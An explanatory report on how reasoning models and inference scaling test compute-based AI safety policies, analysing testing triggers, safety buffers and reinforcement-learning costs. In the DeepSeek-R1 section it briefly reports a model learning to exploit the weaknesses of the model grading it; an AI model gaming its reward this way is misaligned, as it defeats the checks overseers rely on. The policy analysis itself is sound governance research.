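# Reasoning models and inference scaling as a test of AI safety policies tied to compute

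## How reasoning models are made and what compute-based safety rules do

In AI, compute means the amount of arithmetic a computer carries out, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of operations used to produce it, and for the largest language models it exceeds 10^25. From 2023, AI developers and lawmakers attached safety duties to this number. Some leading companies committed to retesting their models for dangerous abilities after every twofold, fourfold or sixfold rise in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. The European Union and later California set legal thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP respectively, above which a model or its developer has extra duties. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems while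 they run, calls the outcome "a governance of training".

Compute was a sensible basis for safety rules because models had for years improved fairly predictably as developers trained them with more compute and data. Developers can also estimate compute before training starts, which nobody can do with dangerous abilities. Then in September 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a model named o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1's accuracy on hard mathematics rose with more reinforcement learning after its basic training, and rose further with more computation spent on each answer.

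### From text predictor to reasoning model

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the model processes an enormous amount of text and predicts each next token (a word or part of one). After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute at six floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter per token, which gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

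A pretrained model can plausibly continue almost any text, including a mathematical solution, but it is often wrong. Developers have long added a second stage, post-training, to turn it into a useful assistant, mostly by having it imitate good answers and by rewarding the kind of answers people prefer. They make reasoning models with a different kind of post-training, which uses reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check.

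Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) described the procedure in *DeepSeek-R1*. They trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning alone to the base version of DeepSeek-V3, which had only been pretrained. In each training step, the model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. The attempts differed because the model picks tokens partly at random. A simple program scored them. In mathematics, it compared the final answer, which the model had to put in a fixed place, with the known solution. In programming, it ran the code against test cases. Attempts also earned a reward for keeping the reasoning and the answer between the proper tags, but nobody graded the reasoning itself.

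The next operation compares each attempt with the others on the same question. If attempt *i* received reward r_i, its "advantage" is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

If four of sixteen attempts are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training changes the parameters to make the tokens of right attempts more probable and those of wrong attempts less probable, with a limit on how far each step can move the model. If all sixteen attempts are right, or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the question contributes nothing. The method therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

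The team repeated this for 10,400 steps. The model's answers grew steadily longer, although the team did not reward length itself. The model more often checked a result, went back or tried another route, and its score on AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the team doubled the maximum answer length at about step 8,200, both length and accuracy jumped.

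All this took little material by the standards of pretraining. At 512 attempts a step, the model wrote about 5.3 million attempts. Had every one of them run to the maximum length, they would have come to some 211 billion tokens, or 1.4% of the number in pretraining. (The share of compute is somewhat larger than that, since the model must first write each token and then learn from it.)

Reinforcement learning still depends on pretraining. Guo and colleagues attribute their success partly to the base model, which had been trained on a lot of mathematics and code and could already produce plausible solutions for the procedure to select from. The method also needs a reliable checker. No fixed rule can separate good writing from bad, for example, and when the team used another model to score answers on such tasks, longer training taught the system to exploit that model's weaknesses. R1, the version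 DeepSeek offered as its main product, needed extra rounds of training on curated examples and human preferences, partly because R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese in the same chain of reasoning.

### Spending compute when the model runs

Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model. It used to matter little for safety policy because a given model used roughly the same small amount on every token and its answers were short. A reasoning model can write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers, and generating 20,000 tokens takes about a hundred times as much compute as generating 200.

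Besides having a model reason for longer, a user can apply more compute by having it solve the same problem many times and taking the most common answer. On the 2024 AIME, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem and 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, which took 64 times the compute. It scored 93% when OpenAI generated 1,000 attempts per problem and used a better selection method, a learned scoring function, to choose among them.

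Repeated attempts help most when something outside the model reveals which attempt worked. OpenAI gave a version of o1 further training in programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it scored 213 points under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the same model scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. An agent is a model connected to tools such as a command line and left to work over many steps. It can improve on blind resubmission by running its code, reading the error message, revising the code and running it again. How much an agent can do depends on how long its operator lets it continue.

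Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, plotted benchmark scores against the number of tokens models used and found that the gains from using more tokens flattened out in every release period. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given token budget. To reach the same score on a test of graduate-level science, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while models trained with a tenth of that needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the two counts differ by a factor of about 14, which is nearer 1.2. On either figure, extra inference can make up for a tenfold shortfall in training on this test. Using that many more tokens is affordable for a few important questions but expensive for every question from every user.

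It also matters who uses inference compute, and for what. The philosopher Toby Ord distinguished two uses in an essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), and developed the distinction in a technical report, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). *Inference-at-deployment* is compute used to serve a request. *Inference-during-training* is compute that a developer uses to generate material for further training by running a model. The second kind includes R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts and the worked solutions that a reasoning model writes to train its successor.

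Ord uses AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, to illustrate how far inference-during-training might lead. Its neural network could suggest moves without search, but a search procedure that consulted the network thousands of times per move played better. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves that the search chose, ran the search again with the improved network, and repeated this many times. After 40 days the program had a rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, the network was rated 3,055, which is professional strength. Using compute for search during training had produced skill that was stored in the network's weights. It is uncertain whether language models can improve in the same way, and as of October 2025 Ord had not seen any laboratory achieve this.

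The two uses have different consequences for a safety rule. The gains from inference-during-training end up in the weights, so anyone who tests the finished model measures them. Inference-at-deployment does not change the weights or the training-compute figure, but the same model performs better for whoever pays for more inference, perhaps long after the tests.

### From trigger to safeguard

Company safety policies are mostly if-then commitments: if a model has a certain dangerous capability, then certain safeguards must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a model that could guide a malicious person without specialist training through producing a weapon of mass destruction, with a substantial chance of success. A company with such a model would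 have to make sure that determined users could not get this advice from it and that thieves could not easily copy its weights.

Under the commitment, the developer must rerun its dangerous-capability tests whenever an *evaluation trigger* is met, such as a certain growth in compute, a set date, or a planned release. It then compares the results with a *capability threshold*, the level of dangerous ability at which it must strengthen its safeguards.

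The comparison is difficult because nobody can ethically run the experiment that would settle it, in which novices try to build a real weapon with the model's help. Developers instead use tests that are easier than the real task, such as hard biology questions. A model that fails these would presumably fail the real task too, but passing them is much weaker evidence that it would succeed. Policies can therefore set the warning threshold below the level of ability that would be dangerous, leaving a margin called the *safety buffer*. The result also depends on elicitation, the work of drawing out everything a model can do, since a model that seems harmless under one prompt may do much better with other prompts, more tools or further fine-tuning. The Carnegie Endowment paper acknowledged in September 2024, the month of o1's announcement, that later improvements in elicitation might give a model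 abilities that its tests had missed.

Anthropic, the first major AI company to publish such a policy, treated the trigger as one of the policy's two main components. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023), who heads the company, explained that the general trend of improvement was predictable but the moment at which a model would acquire a specific skill was not. Anthropic therefore tested "at regular intervals along the compute scaling curve" to avoid creating a dangerous capability without knowing it.

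A company's AI safety policy can include capability thresholds without a testing schedule, or the reverse. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve published company policies. Nine defined capability thresholds and nine specified when or how often to test, but the two groups were not identical. xAI defined thresholds but gave no timing, while the Korean company Naver gave timing but defined no thresholds. Legal compute thresholds serve a different purpose, which is to determine which models or developers are subject to the law's duties.

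An example with invented numbers shows how the timing can fail on its own. A developer scores dangerous ability on a scale where 100 marks the point of real danger. It sets its alarm at 80 and tests again whenever training compute has quadrupled, because in its experience a quadrupling adds about 15 points. A model that scores 79, just below the alarm, will then reach about 94 by the next test, setting off the alarm while still about 6 points below the danger mark.

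Now the developer takes a model that scored 70 and puts it through reinforcement learning on checkable problems. This adds 5% to the training compute and 35 points to the score. The model stands at 105. But compute has grown by a factor of 1.05, the trigger requires a factor of 4, and so nobody runs the test. The threshold was in the right place, and the test would have given the right answer. What failed was the assumption that ability could not rise by more than 15 points before compute had quadrupled. (A separate duty to test before every release would catch this model on its way to the public, though not while the company was already using it internally.)

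Reasoning models tested real rules of this design in the same way. The main questions are what companies and lawmakers had assumed about compute when they chose their thresholds, whether the rules' wording covered gains from reinforcement learning and inference, whether the first reasoning models would have triggered them, and what developers and lawmakers had changed by late 2026.

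## The argument for testing at every multiple of compute

Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023. ARC Evals, the testing organisation now called METR, helped the company, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*. A week later ARC Evals made the general case for such policies in a post now listed as METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). By May 2024 OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similarly structured policies. All three companies tied their tests to effective compute, but they chose different multiples and made different provisions for progress from other sources.

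### Three testing schedules

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would count as ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. Anthropic committed to testing for ASL-3 abilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. If a test gave warning of ASL-3 abilities before the ASL-3 security measures were ready, the company would pause training.

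OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, under which it rates a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI promised to run its tests "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", including after a more than twofold rise in effective compute or a "major algorithmic breakthrough".

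The capability thresholds in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, are called Critical Capability Levels. The company was "aiming" to test its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It estimated that a sixfold rise corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. (Compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by training tokens, so increasing each by a factor of about 2.45 gives six.)

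| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in effective compute | 4x, also mid-training | more than 2x | 6x |
| Other occasions for a test | every 3 months | "major algorithmic breakthrough" | every 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
| Safety buffer | 6x | no figure | at least the interval between tests |
| Status | commitment | commitment, in a beta version | aim, with implementation by early 2025 |

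Anthropic said it would not test continuously, because evaluating a model partway through training takes effort and a serious test would probably require fine-tuning the model first. None of the three companies gave a reason for its particular multiple.

Nor did any of them write out the argument for the schedule step by step. But a schedule of this kind protects anyone only if four things are true:

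- Dangerous abilities rise with effective compute smoothly enough that a given multiple can raise them only so far.
- The developer knows in advance how much compute a model will use, and can plan the tests around it.
- Between two tests, improvements from other sources are either small or slow.
- A safety buffer covers whatever remains.

If all four hold, no model can go from safe to dangerous without a test in between. There were reasonable objections to each in 2023, and the people who drafted the policies had considered most of those objections.

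### Whether ability rises smoothly

Testing at intervals only requires a limit on how far ability can rise while effective compute grows fourfold. Nobody has to predict when a particular skill will appear, which Amodei had said was impossible.

It was not obvious that such a limit exists. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thought the approach was most likely to fail in the most dangerous situations, "where something discontinuous happens". Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, complained more generally that researchers do not yet understand the way many capabilities scale.

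Modest improvements at each step of a task can cause sudden jumps in a model's overall success rate. Suppose a cyberattack takes ten steps and fails if any one of them goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete the attack in about 11% of attempts (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11). At 95% per step, it will complete the attack in about 60% of attempts.

The drafters responded by making the alarm very sensitive. For autonomous replication, Anthropic listed five sample tasks, each meant to take a human expert two to eight hours, such as writing a simple worm that spreads to almost undefended machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks set off the alarm. Anthropic reasoned that a model that succeeds a tenth of the time can probably be improved to succeed much more often. Under this rule, a model with an 11% chance of success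 on each try has about a 69% chance of passing the task, so the alarm can go off well before the model becomes reliable.

Opinions differed on how much this testing improved safety. Paul Christiano, whom ARC Evals credited with much of the thinking behind these policies, saw a more than 90% chance that Anthropic's tests would give warning before an irreversible catastrophe. Beth Barnes of ARC Evals basically agreed, and added that the details of elicitation mattered to her: the one-in-ten pass mark, about $1,000 of inference compute per task, and good fine-tuning and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps). She said she would welcome criticisms, including an argument that 4x intervals are too large and that a model could "blow past the intended capability limits" between tests.

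Smooth progress was a reasonable working assumption, but the size of the compute interval between tests was closer to a guess. None of the three companies' policies included a measurement of how fast any dangerous ability rises with effective compute. Anthropic acknowledged that it was unclear how much more scaling would produce a significant risk of catastrophe. ARC Evals acknowledged that developers might not be able to build tests that reliably give early warning without constant false alarms.

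### Whether developers know the compute in advance

Before training starts, a developer decides how many chips to use and for how long. It can therefore schedule a test for each time compute will have quadrupled and have a testing team ready. If training proceeds at a constant rate, a run reaches a quarter of its total compute after a quarter of its time, so the last fourfold increase takes the remaining three-quarters. In a four-month run, the last two tests would come after one month and at the end.

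However, the companies had tied their tests to effective compute, which a developer can't simply schedule. Anthropic defined it as roughly the compute needed to train a model if pretraining and fine-tuning techniques had not improved. If a new method makes training twice as efficient, a developer that doubles its actual compute has quadrupled its effective compute. The developer learns how much the method helps only by trying it and checking the results, such as how well the model predicts text it has not seen. Google DeepMind had in mind a similar single metric that combines model size, data, algorithmic progress and compute. OpenAI used the term without defining it.

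The companies could reply that they did not need an exact figure beforehand. Anthropic would track the model's abilities during training and forecast them internally before each run. OpenAI's preparedness team would send leadership a monthly report that included risk forecasts. This is a fair reply for a better pretraining method, because its benefits appear gradually during the run and the developer can bring the next test forward.

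The argument works less well for a technique that developers apply to a finished model, because they can't tell from the pretraining run how much the technique will add. They can measure the gain after trying it, but only if their measure of effective compute captures that kind of improvement.

### Whether other gains are small or slow

The drafters knew that models could improve without much more training compute. ARC Evals said in a footnote to its 2023 post that by "scaling" it also meant better tools, prompting, elicitation and fine-tuning. Anthropic's definition also included algorithmic improvements. In October 2023, before it had published its framework, OpenAI (2023) explained that it had avoided the name "responsible scaling policy" because there could be "dramatic increases in capability without significant increase in scale", for example through better algorithms. This roughly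 describes what happened with o1 eleven months later.

Testers can account for such gains by including them in the test. OpenAI planned to measure the "worst known case" by testing versions of a model that it had fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse. Google DeepMind counted any capability that would result from "reasonably foreseeable" fine-tuning and scaffolding. Anthropic's definition of ASL-3 covered a model that could become dangerous through further post-training costing less than 1% of its total training cost, using the best techniques the company knew of at the time. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) aimed for a score that reflects what a model could do with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement", partly because people who want to misuse a model may fine-tune or otherwise modify it.

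Anthropic applied the same thinking to inference compute. Its tests for autonomous abilities allowed about $1,000 of inference per attempt, which Anthropic considered roughly equal to eight hours of an expert's work. The testers were to raise this budget to account for known improvements in inference or elicitation that they had not yet implemented.

All this covers only techniques that somebody already knows or can foresee. Anthropic's 1% limit also matters, because reinforcement learning on the scale of R1-Zero's could fall above or below it. If it fell above the limit, a model that such training would make dangerous did not count as ASL-3 until someone had carried out the training.

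To account for unforeseen techniques, Anthropic and Google DeepMind added a test every three months. They expected improvements in fine-tuning and tools to build up gradually, but neither company gave evidence of how much could change in three months. Anthropic explained in a later version of its policy, which METR quotes in a November 2024 comparison of the three companies, that it used calendar time because it had no metric yet for the effect of such improvements.

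Barnes gave one of the few numerical estimates of the risk. She thought there was perhaps a one-in-a-thousand chance that the right scaffolding and fine-tuning could overcome the key limitations of the AI agents of the time. For her, that was enough that if she ran the world, she would not be scaling up those systems or releasing their weights. But the chance was still remote, and her estimate concerned techniques that might be applied to existing models, not how much a new kind of training might add to the next ones.

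### What a sixfold buffer covers

Anthropic's remaining protection was the safety buffer. The company aimed to set its warning threshold so that a model that had just reached it would need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous.

In the worst case, a model is tested just before it would have set off the alarm, at one-sixth of the danger level. The next test comes after a fourfold rise, at four-sixths of that level, so the model would still have to grow by a factor of 1.5 to become dangerous.

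Anthropic made the buffer larger than the interval "so model training can continue safely while evaluations take place". If effective compute grows by a factor of 1.2 during the tests, the 1.5x margin falls to 1.25x. Better elicitation would use up the same margin, although Anthropic had not set it aside for that purpose.

Suppose that between the two tests someone finds a better way to elicit a model's abilities, which improves performance as much as tripling the training compute would. Researchers call this factor the technique's compute-equivalent gain. The 3x is invented, because none of the policies contains an estimate. If the developer's measure of effective compute misses the gain, the next test still comes after a fourfold rise. By then the model has improved by the equivalent of a 4 × 3 = 12x increase in compute, which puts it at twice the danger level because the buffer allowed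 for only 6x.

In general, if 1 marks the danger level, the highest point that a model can reach by its next test is

(interval between tests × gain that the measure misses) ÷ buffer

| Interval and buffer | No missed gain | Missed gain of 1.5x | Missed gain of 3x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x interval, 6x buffer (Anthropic) | 0.67 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 2x interval, 6x buffer | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 6x interval, 6x buffer (Google DeepMind) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

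Anthropic itself raised the possibility shown in the middle row. It suggested that higher safety levels might need a test at every doubling of effective compute, or a larger buffer "to account for pace of development of post-training or elicitation techniques". Testing at every doubling would have been just enough to cover a 3x gain, provided that training stopped during the tests.

These worst cases assume that the model was just under the alarm at its last test. Suppose instead that it was equally likely to be anywhere in the fourfold stretch below the alarm, measured in doublings. A missed gain of 3x would then take the model past the danger level if its last test fell within one doubling of the alarm. Because the stretch contains two doublings, this would happen half the time, which is still a poor result for a system designed to prevent overshooting.

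The arithmetic also holds only if the measure of effective compute leaves out the gain. If Anthropic had counted the 3x gain as effective compute, the next test would have been due after actual compute had grown by only a third, and the model would have reached 0.67 as before. So the same technique could leave the buffer adequate or badly inadequate, depending on how the developer measured effective compute.

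The three-month tests help if the gain builds up slowly. A 3x gain spread evenly over nine months is about 1.44x per quarter, which just fits within the 1.5x margin. Anthropic's schedule could therefore tolerate missed gains of about fivefold a year, even if effective compute quadrupled every quarter, as long as the gains arrived steadily and training paused during the tests. In a quarter when effective compute only doubled, there would be room for a 3x gain. So "small or slow" can be read as no more than 1.5x between tests when effective compute quadruples each quarter, and somewhat more when it grows more slowly.

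Google DeepMind left itself less room. In a footnote, it said it was confident that a model would pass its early-warning tests before it was "6x in effective compute or 3 months of fine-tuning away" from the critical level. The minimum buffer is therefore the same size as the interval between tests, with no extra margin guaranteed. The company also treated compute and fine-tuning as alternatives, though a model can improve through both at once. After a fivefold rise in effective compute and ten weeks of fine-tuning, no test is due, but the combined improvement may be greater than either part of the buffer was meant to cover.

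OpenAI gave no figure for a buffer and relied instead on shorter intervals and forecasts. Its security requirements applied as soon as it forecast that a model would reach high risk, to allow time to put protections in place. With a test at every doubling, a missed gain of 3x would let a model improve by the equivalent of a 6x increase in compute between tests. That could be too much, depending on how far below the danger level OpenAI's tests would have raised concern, which the company did not specify.

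Another problem with Anthropic's sixfold figure is that nobody can set a test directly to "six times below danger". Anthropic implemented the buffer through a pass mark of 50% on its autonomy tasks, which it called conservative. It did not show that a model which passes half of these tasks would need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous, rather than two times or twenty. To show this, it would have needed to know how performance on the tasks rises with compute and at what point the ability becomes dangerous. If the buffer was too large, the company would have had to pause for no good reason, but once it found that the alarm was overly conservative, it could design new tests, update the policy and resume training.

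It also planned what to do if it found that a model had already passed the next safety level during training. It would immediately lock down access to the weights, and its leaders would decide whether to delete them. It would then change the policy to prevent a repeat, for instance by testing more often.

### Clauses for time and for breakthroughs

The second of two imaginary cases that OpenAI used to illustrate its framework involves a gain that does not come from compute. The preparedness team discovers a much more effective prompting technique. It updates its estimates and now expects cybersecurity risk to reach "critical" within six months, when a new model finishes training. The team asks for a fast-track decision. An internal advisory group accepts the evidence, and the chief executive agrees. OpenAI then strengthens its security against theft and stops training the new model until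 it has protections that will keep the remaining risk at "high" or below.

So OpenAI had considered that a better technique could create danger, and that it could act on a forecast before a dangerous model existed. But in its scenario the company has six months to act, because the risk becomes critical only with the next model. If the technique had raised an existing model to critical risk at once, the preparedness team would have had no time to prepare. The scenario also assumes that OpenAI's own safety team makes the discovery. A research team developing a new product might not see its work as a reason to call for safety tests.

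Anthropic also considered what it would do if it learned that a model already available to customers was more capable than its tests had shown. It would stop offering the model to new customers and check whether existing uses posed a serious risk. It expected that the buffer would make withdrawing the model unnecessary in most cases. As the arithmetic shows, in the worst case that expectation held only for a missed gain of up to 1.5x, and Anthropic had no evidence that new techniques would stay within that limit.

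Each of these provisions can bind a company only if someone can tell that a test is due before running it. A calendar deadline is the easiest to check, because anyone who knows the date of the last test can tell whether three months have passed. A fourfold rise in effective compute is harder to check, since an outsider would need the company's training records and its method of calculation.

Outsiders can hardly check whether OpenAI has kept its promise to test after a "major algorithmic breakthrough," because the company did not define the phrase, name anyone to decide when it applied, or set a deadline for the tests. The broader promise to test for any non-trivial change in capability is hard to apply, since a developer may need to run the tests to find out whether capability has changed. Cheap general benchmarks could serve as a first check, but OpenAI did not commit to using them this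 way.

The vague wording had some merit. Nobody in 2023 could have listed every technique that would matter, and a precise list might have left out reinforcement learning on checkable problems, which "major algorithmic breakthrough" describes quite well. But the phrase let a company that would usually be eager to release its latest discovery decide whether that discovery counted. It also drew little attention at the time. In the summary that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI promised tests "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs" and did not mention breakthroughs in that sentence. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise described the rule as a test at least every time effective training compute doubled.

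OpenAI also had no firm rule requiring tests at regular intervals. METR wrote in its 2024 comparison that all three companies required such tests, as well as tests after growth in compute, but this overstated OpenAI's commitment. The company promised monthly reports, whose frequency its leaders could change, and mentioned "regular monthly evaluations" only in the hypothetical case about prompting.

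The three-month rules were more definite but also had gaps. Anthropic's began with the words "During model training and fine-tuning", which leaves it unclear whether the rule covered a finished model. Its stated purpose suggests that it should, since tools can improve without further training. Google DeepMind's phrase "3 months of fine-tuning progress" could mean three calendar months or the amount of improvement that three months usually brings. If progress sped up, that amount of improvement would arrive in less than three months. Google DeepMind also planned to implement its framework only by early 2025, and o1 appeared before then.

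Even a clear three-month rule limits only how long a model goes untested, not how much it improves in that time. A developer could begin and finish a round of reinforcement learning between two tests, and its staff could use the resulting model for weeks before the next test was due. OpenAI later acknowledged in *Updating our preparedness framework* that advances in reasoning allowed it to improve models more frequently and "sometimes without major new training runs".

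## Where the capability gains of 2024 to 2026 came from

The testing schedules of 2023 were adequate for new techniques only if the resulting gains were small or slow. The gains from reasoning training were large and rapid. Between late 2024 and mid-2025, the leading models improved a great deal while pretraining hardly grew. It is less clear how much reinforcement learning this took, because most developers keep the figures secret, and very little information is public about the flagship models of 2026.

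### Models with the same pretraining

Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary assistant built on the same pretraining is the best way to see what reasoning training adds. This can be done directly with DeepSeek's models, since R1 and the assistant version of DeepSeek-V3 share a base. It can probably be done with OpenAI's models too. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, claims in *RL environments and RL for science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o, and that post-training therefore accounts for 18 months of improvement. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, is a little more cautious in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, calling GPT-4o the "likely predecessor" of o1. It agrees that o1's gains did not come from a lot more training compute.

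The figures below come from OpenAI for the first pair of models and from *DeepSeek-R1* for the second. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, Codeforces is a programming contest site, and MMLU is a broad test of academic knowledge.

| Test, one attempt per question | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 74.4% | 39.2% | 79.8% |
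| GPQA Diamond | 50.6% | 77.3% | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,673 | 1,134 | 2,029 |
| MMLU | 88.0% | 90.8% | 88.5% | 90.8% |

(The two companies ran their Codeforces tests differently, so those ratings are comparable only within each pair.)

The largest gains were in mathematics and programming contests, where a program can check the answer. R1 gained much less on tests of factual recall, and its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, rose only from 42.0% to 49.2%. DeepSeek attributed the small SWE-bench gain to having little reinforcement learning data for software engineering. Besides reinforcement learning, R1's extra training included fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 of these were reasoning samples that an earlier version of the model had written and DeepSeek had filtered for correct answers.

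OpenAI's results also allow a rough comparison between better training and more attempts. Voting among 64 attempts, which takes 64 times the compute, raised GPT-4o's AIME score by 4 points, from 9.3% to 13.4%. Switching from GPT-4o to o1 added 65 points with a single attempt, and voting among 64 then added another 9. So a user could not have brought GPT-4o close to o1 by running it more often.

But those 65 points are not all due to training, because a single attempt by o1 is far longer than one by GPT-4o, and OpenAI ran o1 at its highest setting for thinking time. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord tried to separate the effects of training and longer answers. In the comparison he describes, reinforcement learning gave a notable boost at a fixed answer length and also let the model make good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer. The longer chains contributed more to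 the score than the boost did. Ord made the same point in an earlier essay, *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*.

The effects of the training and of longer answers are hard to separate in practice, because the training makes the long answers useful. The new ability is in the weights, but safety testers will see it only if they let the model write at length.

### What o3 did with more attempts

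OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, showed the effect of inference compute on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. People find most of the puzzles easy, but GPT-4o had scored only 5%, and ARC Prize noted at the time that o1's scores were modest compared with its results in mathematics.

In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested a preview of o3 on 100 private tasks at two levels of compute. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives these results, with costs that the foundation later recalculated at the price of a comparable OpenAI model:

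| | Low compute | High compute |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per task | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens for all 100 tasks | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Cost per task | $26 | $4,560 |

Dividing the tokens by the number of attempts gives about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both columns. The extra spending therefore went to more attempts of the same length. About 172 times as much compute raised the score by 12 points, which halved the share of tasks the model got wrong. Most of the improvement over GPT-4o was already there with six attempts, though even this "low" setting used roughly 335,000 tokens a task. ARC Prize could pay a person about $5 to solve the same task.

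ARC Prize concluded that no amount of additional compute would have got GPT-4 to this level, and that the progress came from new ideas. The first claim is a guess, though a reasonable one given the flat results of earlier models. The second is hard to check because OpenAI did not disclose how o3 worked. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with.

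The o3 that OpenAI released to customers in April 2025 was a different model from the preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) found that the released model scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it answered only 37 of the 100 tasks, too few for a reliable score. It scored below 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, at the low and medium settings. OpenAI said that the released model had less inference compute than the preview, and that it had tuned the model for chat and other product uses.

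The 87.5% score comes from the o3 preview and does not measure the ability of the released product. But a rule meant to catch dangerous abilities early has to cover the preview too, because OpenAI had a more capable system in-house four months before it released a weaker one to the public.

### What the reinforcement learning cost

DeepSeek is the only developer of a leading reasoning model from this period to have published detailed costs. It used 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1. Including the preparation of fine-tuning data, the total was 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 cost around $6 million at the same rate, so reasoning training added about 5%. These figures exclude salaries and earlier experiments on a smaller model, which DeepSeek ran on different chips.

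The share of arithmetic was probably smaller still, because chips run inefficiently during reinforcement learning, when much of their time goes to generating text one token after another. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a 2026 analysis, assumes chips reach 5–20% of their theoretical speed during reinforcement learning, compared with 15–35% during pretraining. An H800 can in theory do about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 5–20% of that speed, the 142,000 chip-hours DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero and R1 would amount to between 2.5 × 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1–3% of the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of V3's pretraining.

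Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, from 2025, gives a much higher estimate of the compute used for R1's reinforcement learning, at 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 20% of pretraining. It assumes that the model generated about 2 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's own figures rule this estimate out, or nearly so. R1-Zero could not have generated more than about 211 billion tokens with the settings that DeepSeek reported. Even if the chips had worked at 8-bit precision, which doubles their speed, they would have had to run at about 60% of their theoretical maximum to reach Epoch AI's figure. The lower estimate strengthens the case that capability gains can take little compute.

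Epoch AI also worked out the figures for two other reasoning models whose developers had published enough detail:

| Model | Reinforcement learning compute | Share of base model's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning | under 10^20 FLOP | under 0.01% |
| Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra | about 10^23 FLOP | under 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Epoch AI's estimate | 6 × 10^23 FLOP | about 20% |
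| DeepSeek-R1, from reported chip-hours | 0.25–1 × 10^23 FLOP | about 1–3% |

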